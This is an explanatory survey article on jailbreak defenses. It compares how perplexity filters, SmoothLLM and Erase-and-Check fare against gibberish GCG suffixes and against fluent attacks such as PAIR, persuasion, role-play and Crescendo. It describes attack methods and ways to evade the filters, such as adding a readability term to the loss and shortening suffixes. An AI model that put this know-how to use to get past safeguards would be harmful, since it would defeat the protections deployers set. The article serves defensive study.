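# Do defenses against gibberish optimized prompts also stop fluent persuasive attacks on language models?

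## Optimized prompts, fluent attacks, and what carry-over means

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks attach a string of apparent nonsense, found by automated search, to a plainly harmful request. Others use ordinary language, such as an appeal to authority, a character for the model to play, or a conversation that gradually moves toward the forbidden subject. Developers have built many defenses, often with one kind of attack in mind. But new attacks keep appearing, which is why *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls for detectors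 that generalize to attacks they have not seen. One case of this problem is whether a defense against nonsense strings also stops a persuasive paragraph, and vice versa. It is a good case to study because the two kinds of text look so different.

### Safety training and its gaps

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the internet, and is then fine-tuned. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which people compare candidate answers and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. Some comparisons reward helpful answers and others reward harmless ones, and the model learns to refuse from the latter. Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove what the model learned earlier. *Great, Now Write an Article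 About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

The standard explanation for why the gap closes so easily comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways for safety training to fail. Under *competing objectives*, a prompt pits the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Developers penalize a model for refusing harmless instructions, so an attacker can wrap a harmful request in harmless-looking instructions that leave little room for a refusal. Under *mismatched generalization*, the prompt takes a form that the model can read but that safety training never covered, such as Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tried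 on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Both models date from 2023, so the figure does not measure how vulnerable current models are.

Peláez-González and colleagues add a third failure, lack of robustness, in which small changes that would not affect a human reader can flip the model's behavior. They classify nonsense strings as this kind of failure and persuasion as a case of competing objectives. If the two kinds of attack exploit separate weaknesses, fixing one weakness should do little to stop the other attack. But the classification is based on how each attack works in theory, and the two categories are not fully separate. The best-known nonsense attack searches for text that makes the model open its answer with agreement, and its designers took that goal from handwritten jailbreaks that ask for such an opening. Wei and colleagues list those handwritten jailbreaks as a case of competing objectives.

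### The range of attacks

That best-known attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It leaves the user's harmful request as it stands and adds an *optimized suffix*, a string, usually unreadable, that automated search over tokens has found. Write the whole prompt, suffix included, as the tokens $x_{1:n}$, and write $x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}$ for a target opening of $H$ tokens in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. GCG looks for the suffix that minimizes the negative log-probability of that opening:

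$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(x^{*}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{*}_{n+1:n+i-1}\right)$$

If the model assigns the agreeable opening a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss is about 6.9 (using natural logarithms); at a probability of 1 in 2, it is about 0.7. Zou and colleagues target only the opening because a harmful question has many possible answers, so no single text makes a good target, and because an opening of this form suits any request. They expect a model that has begun to comply to continue.

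At each step, the search uses gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to a change at each position, to find promising replacement tokens. It tries a random batch of these swaps, computes the true loss for each and keeps the best one. The loss does not reward grammar or sense, and the result usually has neither. Zou and colleagues also summed the loss over many requests and several models. This produced suffixes that worked on systems whose internals they could not see, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude (all 2023 models). Researchers call this transfer, meaning that one attack works on several models. It differs from carry-over, defined below, which concerns one defense and several attacks.

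AutoDAN keeps the objective and changes the text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start from a handwritten role-play jailbreak, have a language model produce variants of it, and then breed the variants with a genetic algorithm, which swaps sentences between prompts and replaces words with near-synonyms. The variants that survive are those with the lowest loss, and the loss is GCG's. What comes out is readable prose that an optimizer has nevertheless tuned against a particular model. (A second, unrelated attack also has the name AutoDAN. It uses gradients and adds a readability term to the loss.)

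A *fluent attack* is a jailbreak in ordinary language, and it too can be written by a machine. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to revise the prompt. Its instructions build on logical appeal, the endorsement of an authority, or role-play. PAIR often needed fewer than twenty queries to the target, while GCG used about 256,000 per request in the same comparison. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which the attacker writes several variants at every step and a second model discards the weak ones before they reach the target.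 On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, this raised the success rate from 78% to 94% with 60% fewer queries.

Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) rely on a catalog of persuasion techniques instead of a search for a better prompt. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew on psychology, communication research and marketing to build a taxonomy of 40 techniques in 13 strategies, including logical appeal, expert endorsement, storytelling and threats. They trained a model to rewrite a harmful request using a given technique, so that the request includes a reason to answer it. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, while threats worked poorly. The attack had a success rate of at least 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but failed almost completely on the Claude models available at the time.

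Role-play is older than all of these. In the widely shared "Do Anything Now" prompts, a user tells the model, in dense detail, to act as a character without restrictions. Zeng and colleagues distinguish role-play, which treats the model as something that follows instructions, from persuasion, which gives it reasons to agree. One prompt can do both, as PAIR's prompts often do.

Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over several messages. In Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues designed, the user opens with a harmless question near the forbidden subject, then keeps asking the model to build on its last reply. No single message needs to look objectionable. They compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. "Foot-in-the-door" is also technique number 8 in the persuasion taxonomy. People carry out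 multi-turn attacks well without automation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) paid experienced testers to break defended models with no limit on turns. Almost 92% of the successful attempts on a standard set of harmful requests took more than one turn.

A defense that stopped every optimized suffix and every persuasive paragraph would still have many other attacks to stop. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who attack deployed systems. Of these, 19 hid their inputs and outputs in ciphers, and many of the 28 combined several techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

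### Five properties a defense might use

A defense has to take hold of something. The table compares the attacks on five properties that could offer a grip.

| Attack | Readable | Where the adversarial content sits | Likely effect of small edits | Access needed to create it | Does the text argue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | In extra tokens after an intact request | Large | Model weights | No |
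| AutoDAN | Yes | In a scenario placed before an intact request | Uncertain | Token probabilities from the model | Partly, through the scenario it inherits |
| PAIR, TAP | Yes | Throughout a rewritten request | Small | Chat access | Often |
| PAP | Yes | Throughout a rewritten request | Small | Chat access | Yes |
| Role-play | Yes | In a frame around the request | Small | Chat access | It offers a fiction more than a reason |
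| Multi-turn | Yes | Across several messages and the model's own replies | Small | Chat access | Seldom within one message |

The obvious difference between gibberish and fluent attacks is readability. Gibberish has high perplexity, meaning that a reference language model assigns it a very low probability, and ordinary prose has low perplexity. Of the attacks in the table, GCG produces optimized gibberish, while AutoDAN produces text that is optimized but readable. A defense that stops GCG but not AutoDAN is probably reacting to the gibberish. One that stops both may be reacting to something that the optimization does.

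Where an attack puts the harmful content affects how easily it can be detected. In a GCG prompt, the harmful request remains in plain words, and a reader who ignored the suffix would spot it at once. PAP blends the request into a paragraph about, for example, public safety research. In a Crescendo conversation, the harmful content may exist only in the model's own replies, so a filter that examines each user message separately has very little to detect.

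The column on small edits is the least certain. A search that tunes each token to its neighbors should yield strings that break when a few characters change, and *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) mentions in passing that single suffixes are known to be brittle. Prose remains understandable despite typing errors, and in tests by Zeng and colleagues, random edits lowered PAP's success rate by at most 18 percentage points. The entry for the other fluent attacks is an inference from the same reasoning.

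Access differs from the other four properties because it describes the attacker and can't be detected from the prompt. GCG needs a model's weights to run its search, but anyone can paste a finished suffix into a chat window. Withholding the weights makes suffixes harder to find but doesn't help a defense recognize them.

### Where authors draw the line

The literature has no agreed boundary between the two kinds of attack. Chao and colleagues distinguished token-level jailbreaks, which optimize the input tokens, from prompt-level jailbreaks, which are meaningful to a human reader, and placed PAIR in the second group. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this division, and *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks and defenses by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), labels PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo as prompt-level, GCG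 as token-level and AutoDAN as both.

Other authors classify attacks by procedure, which puts PAIR in the same group as GCG. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, call GCG, PAIR and TAP "feedback-based" because all three use some signal from the target to improve a prompt. Zeng and colleagues also count PAIR and GCG as optimization-based methods, but when they rank attacks by how human they treat the model, they place PAIR beside role-play. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) has one class for all attacks that revise a prompt over many steps, whether by gradient or by language model, and excludes persuasion and role-play from it. Peláez-González and colleagues place TAP with GCG. The term "multi-turn" is also used inconsistently. *MEEA* (2025) applies it to PAIR because the attacker goes through several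 rounds, although the target in PAIR sees each prompt without any history.

Sorting attacks by how their prompts were produced has some merit, because the procedure can leave recognizable patterns in the prompts. Chu and colleagues found that attacks that start from handwritten seeds, including AutoDAN, produce similar prompts, and that even lightweight detectors blocked them completely.

For judging carry-over, it is better to classify attacks by their finished text than by how they were produced. A defense receives the prompt, and perhaps the resulting activations and answer, but never a record of how the prompt was produced. Classifying by procedure can also mislead readers, because a claim that a defense holds against "optimization-based attacks" may mean that it has been shown to stop only gibberish or that it stops fluent prompts as well, depending on the author's taxonomy. Classified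 by text, GCG is at the gibberish end, and PAIR, TAP, PAP, role-play and multi-turn attacks are at the fluent end. AutoDAN counts as a readable attack, although its prompts are produced by an optimizer.

### Success rates and over-refusal

The basic measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. An attack that works on 40 out of 160 requests has a rate of 25%. The rate depends heavily on which requests researchers test and what they count as a harmful answer.

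Early work used a list of phrases to decide whether an answer was harmful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), like the original GCG experiments, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about thirty expressions typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". Under this rule, even a nonsensical reply counts as a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 100 prompts and answers. The phrase-based rule agreed with the humans 80% of the time but called 23% of the harmless cases jailbreaks. They chose the classifier Llama Guard, which had a false alarm rate of only 7%, although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Two models with the same success rate under different judges can therefore differ rather a lot in how often they give harmful answers.

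Studies also allow attackers different numbers of attempts. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to ten trials per request, each using all 40 techniques, so the 92% figure for PAP reflects as many as 400 prompts for one harmful request. Chu and colleagues scored a single response to each candidate prompt. Both choices are valid, but a patient attacker will try many times, and the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to how often that attacker will succeed.

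A defender who faces several attacks needs to know the *worst-case success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeds. This rate can be higher than that of any single attack. If two attacks each work on 30% of requests, the worst-case rate is 30% when they succeed on the same requests and 60% when they succeed on different ones. Li and colleagues computed this rate for six automated attacks, which they called an "ensemble". They described the result as an upper bound on automated attacks, but it holds only for the six they ran. On three defended versions of Llama 3, a 2024 model, their human testers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. Two of the six attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, also write readable prompts, so readability alone does not explain the gap. The human testers held conversations with the models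 and had up to half an hour per attempt.

Defenses often cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Every attack would fail against a model that refuses everything, but the model would be useless. A claim that a defense works on both kinds of attack therefore means little without a figure for how many harmless requests were refused.

### Measuring carry-over

*Carry-over* is protection gained against one kind of attack that also holds against another kind. To measure it, take the success rate of an attack with and without the defense and compute the relative reduction:

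$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate with the defense}}{\text{success rate without the defense}}$$

Comparing the relative reduction in success rate for the kind of attack a defense was built for with the reduction for the other kind shows how much protection carries over. In an invented example, a defense against optimized suffixes cuts their success rate from 80% to 4%, a reduction of 76/80, or 95%. The same defense cuts the success rate of persuasive prompts from 80% to 60%, a reduction of 20/80, or 25%. Some protection carried over, but three of every four persuasive attacks that used to work still do. The same calculation applies to a defense built against persuasion, with the two kinds of attack swapped.

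Relative reductions are a better measure than percentage-point differences because the two kinds of attack rarely have the same success rate before a defense is added. When Zeng and colleagues compared them on Llama 2, persuasion succeeded on 68% of requests and GCG on 16%. A defense that stopped every attack would have lowered the success rate by 68 points for persuasion and 16 for GCG, so measured in points it would have looked about four times as effective against persuasion.

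The ratio is unstable when the starting success rate is low. That test used 50 requests, so 16% means eight successes, and judging one answer differently shifts the reduction by 12.5 percentage points. If an attack hardly works on the undefended model, carry-over can't be measured. The judge, the requests and the number of attempts should also stay the same with and without the defense, and ideally across the two kinds of attack.

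Published results often include only some of the figures needed to measure carry-over. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) looks at a model with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts internal states associated with harmful output. It compares an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks, taken from earlier work, with 54.2% for automated Crescendo attacks. This large gap suggests weak carry-over, but the two figures come from separate experiments, and without the undefended success rates we can't calculate how much the defense reduced each attack's success.

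The table of properties leads to the prediction that a defense will carry over only if both kinds of attack share the property it relies on. Unreadable text is a property of GCG suffixes and of no fluent attack, so a defense that looks for it should greatly reduce the success of GCG attacks and have roughly no effect on fluent ones. Both kinds must still end in a harmful answer, so a defense that examines answers has at least a chance of stopping both. A shared property may well not be enough, since a defense can learn to recognize it only in the form it took in one kind of attack. A defense would count against the prediction if it relied on a property that only one kind has, yet cut the success of the other kind by a similar fraction without refusing more harmless requests.

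## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter is the simplest defense that relies on an attack being unreadable. It measures how unlikely a prompt's text is and blocks the prompt before the assistant answers if the score is too high.

### How a filter scores a prompt

The measurement comes from a *reference model*, which can be the protected model itself or a much smaller one. The reference model runs through the prompt once without generating anything and outputs, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

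$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Each negative log-probability measures how surprising one token is, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 measures about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 measures about 9. The formula averages these values over the prompt and then undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 20 therefore means the reference model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The system refuses prompts with a perplexity above a set threshold and passes the rest to the assistant.

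This calculation does not measure harm. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a standard set of harmful requests, so that all of those requests pass the filter. The assistant still has to refuse them, and the filter only has to remove the suffix that would stop the assistant from refusing.

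Early results on GCG were encouraging. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 GCG prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except some leftover starting strings that had never worked as attacks. But some of the roughly 175,000 harmless prompts used for comparison scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, so one or two odd tokens dominated the average. GCG prompts are longer because the suffix is added to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length, which greatly reduced the false alarms. It caught 355 of 359 held-out GCG attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

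### Long prompts and windows

Averaging over the whole prompt has a weakness that an invented example makes clear. Suppose the tokens of a 20-token suffix cost 9 nats each on average. Alone, the suffix has a perplexity of $e^{9}$, or about 8,100. Attached to a 15-token request that averages 3.5 nats, it gives

$$\exp\left(\frac{15 \times 3.5 + 20 \times 9}{35}\right) = \exp(6.64) \approx 767$$

which passes a threshold of 1,000. If 200 tokens of ordinary prose averaging 3 nats come first, the total is 832.5 nats over 235 tokens, and the perplexity of the whole prompt falls to about 35. The suffix is as strange as before, but the average no longer shows it.

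Jain and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the prompt into 10-token windows, scoring each separately and flagging the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. A 20-token suffix always contains at least one complete window, which scores about 8,100 in the example, however much prose surrounds the suffix. A shorter suffix can straddle a boundary without filling either window. A window with five suffix tokens and five request tokens averages 6.25 nats, a perplexity of about 520. In tests with five small models from 2023, the plain and windowed filters both caught practically every GCG prompt.

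Measuring perplexity over windows of text does not help detect fluent persuasive attacks. A persuasive paragraph that averages 3 nats per token has a perplexity of about 20, and each of its windows has roughly the same perplexity, so none stands out. A threshold low enough to block the paragraph would also block most ordinary prose.

### GCG and PAIR under the same filter

Two experiments measured both kinds of attack with and without a perplexity filter, so carry-over can be calculated. One is in Chao and colleagues' paper on PAIR, the attack in which one language model rewrites a request until another complies. The other is in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 100 harmful requests. The experiments used the same requests but different judges. The table gives success rates without and with the filter, and the relative reduction.

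| Target | PAIR, judged by Llama Guard | GCG, judged by Llama Guard | PAIR, judged by Llama 3 70B | GCG, judged by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% → 81% (8%) | 56% → 3% (95%) | 69% → 69% (0%) | 80% → 3% (96%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% → 17% (67%) | 57% → 1% (98%) | 71% → 17% (76%) | 47% → 0% (100%) |
| GPT-4 | 48% → 40% (17%) | 4% → 0% (100%) | 34% → 30% (12%) | 4% → 0% (100%) |

All three targets date from 2023 or early 2024. The table omits Llama 2 because neither attack worked on more than 4% of requests even without the filter. GCG's 4% success rate on GPT-4 without the filter is also too low to show much about the filter's effect.

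On Vicuna, the filter removed nearly all of GCG's success and almost none of PAIR's, as one would expect of a defense that reacts to unreadable text. On GPT-3.5, however, it seems to have stopped two-thirds or more of the PAIR attacks. The more likely explanation is that some of these prompts would have failed on a second try even without a filter. Both experiments resubmitted prompts that had worked on the undefended model, and because PAIR stops at its first success, some of its prompts will have worked by luck. The filter's decision doesn't depend on the target, so a less likely explanation is that PAIR produced stranger prompts against GPT-3.5 than against the other models. In JailbreakBench, a handwritten template combined with an optimized suffix also lost a third of its success on GPT-3.5 (93% to 61%) but almost nothing on Vicuna (89% to 88%), which suggests that the cause lies with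 GPT-3.5. Submitting the same prompts twice without a filter would show how many fail by chance.

The filter did little to stop that template attack, even though the attack contains an optimized suffix. Its success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 78% to 70%. The readable template around the suffix may have lowered the average perplexity, as the 200 tokens of prose did in the example above.

PAIR is also an imperfect stand-in for persuasion. Chao and colleagues found that its role-play instructions alone could produce 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna, while appeals to authority were typically the least effective strategy. But the filter cannot distinguish role-play from persuasion, so there is little reason to expect a different result for persuasive prompts. In an August 2026 audit, a perplexity filter flagged none of the fluent attacks.

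### What the filter costs an attacker

An attacker who knows about the filter can make readability part of the search. Jain and colleagues tried this by changing the loss that GCG minimizes to

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is GCG's original loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$ penalizes unlikely text and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, nearly all suffixes passed the plain filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Raising $\alpha$ further made the suffixes useless, and the attack did no better than the bare request. Shortening the suffix helped the attacker. At 10 tokens instead of 20, the average success rate before filtering rose from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Even so, the optimizers of 2023 had great difficulty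 finding text that was both effective and likely.

Later attacks have less trouble with perplexity filters because several optimize for readability from the start. These include the gradient-based version of AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, which trains a separate language model to write the suffixes. Their designers moved toward readable text in response to perplexity filters.

How much that restriction costs is the subject of Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They wanted to compare attacks under one common limit on how unlikely a prompt may be, together with an account of the computing power each attack uses. Perplexity from a large language model suits this purpose badly, because the values differ from model to model and nobody can easily say why a given prompt scored high. Boreiko and colleagues used a *bigram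 model* instead, which estimates the probability of each token from the previous one alone, by counting how often pairs of tokens occur in a very large collection of text:

$$p(b \mid a) \approx \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ follows } a}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}$$

A prompt fails if any window of 8 tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, or about 10.6 nats per token. This limit is much higher than a threshold of 1,000 because a model that uses only one previous token assigns ordinary prose a far higher perplexity than GPT-2 does. The limit was chosen so that nearly all natural text would pass.

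With the limit in place, GCG prompts made without regard to it succeeded only about 1% of the time on average. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to search only among prompts within the limit. The adapted attacks had lower success rates on safety-trained models than the original papers reported, but attacks that optimize tokens still did better than those in which a language model writes the prompt. The successful prompts used many rare token pairs, including some typical of computer code or Reddit posts.

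So a likelihood limit weakens optimized attacks but doesn't make them worse than fluent ones. This is less favorable than the 2023 results, although the two limits differ. A bigram limit is probably easier to satisfy than a filter based on a full language model, because a string can consist of plausible pairs and still be nonsense as a whole.

### False alarms

A single typing error can make a perplexity filter reject a harmless prompt. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives the sentence "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137. Adding a second "d" to the last word raises it to about 1,045, above the threshold of 1,000 that suited GCG. Alon and Kamfonas saw high scores for misspelled English, program code, mathematical expressions, unusual symbols and text in other languages, especially in short prompts. A reference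 model trained mostly on English will overestimate how strange a sentence in a rarer language is. The users most likely to be refused are therefore programmers and people who write in such languages or make spelling mistakes.

In Jain and colleagues' tests on ordinary English instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6% of harmless prompts and the windowed filter flagged 9%, with the windowed figure ranging from 2% to 16% depending on the reference model. If one prompt in 1,000 carried an optimized suffix, a filter with a 9% false alarm rate would block about 90 harmless prompts for every attack. Jain and colleagues considered the false alarm rate too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright, and suggested using it to send suspicious prompts to other defenses. JailbreakBench found no substantial rise in refusals on 100 harmless requests, but those were tidy English sentences,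 which such a filter ought to pass.

The choice of harmless text used for comparison can make the filter look much stronger or weaker. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines secret prompts that a model's owner can use to recognize a stolen copy. Some of these prompts come from a method based on GCG, and a small Llama model separated them almost perfectly from real user queries by perplexity alone. Real queries are a fair comparison for a general chat service, but the comparison would be harder for a coding assistant or a service with users in many languages.

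### Newer detectors

The recent paper *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses the same token probabilities to score individual tokens. It also takes each token's neighbors into account, since a suffix is a continuous run of strange tokens while a typing error is usually isolated.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, took on the readable suffixes that plain perplexity misses. Their detector, CPD Online, uses *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions for the next token before that token arrives. The developer's fixed instructions to the model supply a baseline for what is normal. The detector converts each entropy value in the user's message into a standardized deviation $Z_t$ from that baseline and keeps a running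 total that can't fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

The filter raises an alarm when $W_t$ crosses a threshold. In ordinary text, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel out, so $W_t$ keeps returning to zero. In a suffix whose tokens each lie one unit above the baseline, $W_t$ reaches 20 after 20 tokens, even if no single token looks unusual.

The test was deliberately hard, comparing 1,012 prompts with optimized suffixes, most of them from attacks designed for readability, with 1,012 harmless prompts of similar perplexity. On Llama 2 7B, plain perplexity ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 46% of the time, no better than chance. The best windowed filter did so 77% of the time and CPD Online 88%. CPD Online's advantage over the windowed filter was smaller on most of the other five models, and on one of them the windowed filter did slightly better.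 Most of the improvement came from the running total. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues computed it from ordinary token surprise instead of entropy, the figure rose to 92%.

The threshold behind the headline results also produced many false alarms. About a fifth of the prompts it flagged on Llama 2 7B were harmless. Together with the detection rate, this implies that it flagged roughly one in five of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were unusually difficult cases, but the false alarm rate helps explain why Alshaalan and Rodrigues also propose using the detector as a gate for a slower safety classifier. Only prompts with a high score go to the classifier, which was Llama Guard in their tests. When most prompts were harmless, this reduced calls to Llama Guard by 17% to 22% while preserving detection quality.

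The saving was measured only on optimized suffixes, and the gate could let other attacks through. A persuasive prompt has no point where normal text ends and a suffix begins, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that plain malicious requests have entropy similar to that of the developer's instructions. If the same is true of persuasive prompts, many would score low, skip Llama Guard and reach the assistant. The system would then be easier to attack with persuasion than if Llama Guard checked every prompt.

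## Defenses that alter the prompt and compare answers

An optimized suffix is unreadable, usually stops working when a few characters change, and forms a single block after an intact request. Some defenses rely on the last two properties instead of on perplexity. They alter the prompt, usually in several ways, and compare how the model or a safety filter responds to the altered versions. Two of these defenses have mathematical guarantees, but each guarantee holds only for attacks with the property it assumes.

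### SmoothLLM and its vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper of the same name that works with any chat model. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, by inserting characters, replacing characters at scattered positions or overwriting one continuous stretch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the method does not locate the suffix. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the user receives one of them; otherwise, the user receives one of the others.

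In the GCG tests, the judge checked responses for a list of refusal phrases, so the label "jailbreak" meant only that the model had not refused. The vote is in effect between answering and refusing. Harmless questions normally get an answer, so the vote normally returns one, even though it is labeled a jailbreak.

The guarantee requires the suffix to be *k-unstable*, which means that the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change, and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has $n$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the suffix, and the defense replaces $r$ characters at random positions. Let $X$ be the number of replacements that land in the suffix. The probability $\alpha$ that one altered copy defeats the attack is then the probability that $X$ is at least $k$:

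$$\alpha = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad \Pr(X = j) = \binom{s}{j}\binom{n-s}{r-j}\Big/\binom{n}{r}$$

This version ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. It follows *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) because the original paper has the equivalent of $r$ in place of the first $s$ in the second formula, apparently by mistake. The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters means 16 replacements, and about nine of these land in the suffix on average. If the attack breaks after eight changes, $\alpha$ is about 0.8.

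The vote then combines the copies. If $Y$ of them defeat the attack, the defense succeeds when $Y$ is at least half of $N$:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr\left(Y \ge \tfrac{N}{2}\right), \qquad \Pr(Y = j) = \binom{N}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

With ten altered copies, the defense succeeds if at least five stop the attack, because a tie is not a majority for the jailbreak. If each copy has probability $\alpha$ of stopping the attack, the defense succeeds about 99.4% of the time at $\alpha = 0.8$, 62% at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.006% at $\alpha = 0.05$. Voting makes a weak alteration less effective, since a single altered copy would stop the attack 5% of the time at $\alpha = 0.05$.

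Role-play prompts belong near the bottom of that range. Changing 10% of the characters in "You are a character in a story" might give "Yo# are a chara2ter in a stoFy", which most readers and most language models still understand. A longer prompt repeats its scenario, so its effect doesn't depend on any particular character. Breaking it can take more changes than the defense makes, in which case $\alpha$ in the formula is zero and the formula guarantees no protection. Random edits had a modest effect in Zeng and colleagues' tests of persuasive prompts, which is consistent with this explanation.

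Even real suffixes do not stop working at a fixed number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured GCG's success on Llama 2 as the number of changed characters, $k$, rose and fitted the curve $0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$. On this curve, success falls from about 30% with no changes to about 4% after six and never reaches zero. They therefore propose a weaker precondition, under which an attack may still work with probability up to $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. This multiplies the guaranteed $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. PAIR's readable prompts needed a larger $k$ than GCG's for the same $\varepsilon$. If a prompt still works after 95% of such alterations, the guaranteed $\alpha$ is at most 0.05.

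SmoothLLM worked very well against GCG, the attack it was built for. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, both 2023 models, and replacing scattered characters in more than six copies of each prompt brought both rates below 1%. Robey and colleagues also tried adapting GCG to the defense. GCG needs gradients, which random character changes don't provide, so they ran it against a smoothed stand-in for the defended model. The resulting suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. SmoothLLM requires $N$ answers for every prompt and makes the model somewhat less capable. Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% of characters changed and 20 copies.

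### Erase-and-Check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes Erase-and-Check, a defense that depends on where the attack sits in the prompt. It uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes up to $d$ tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion. The system blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful, rather than taking a vote across versions.

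If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a filter that recognizes the request on its own will also catch it with the suffix attached. This guarantees that the detection rate under attack is at least the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier trained for the task. When Kumar and colleagues used GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter without the deletions, suffixes of 20 tokens cut its detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions restored it to over 90%.

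This argument also holds for fluent suffixes, so the guarantee covers a 15-token excuse in plain English, added after an intact request, just as it covers a GCG suffix. But persuasive attacks usually rewrite the request itself, so deleting tokens from the end leaves the first part of a persuasive paragraph rather than the bare request. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request to future work.

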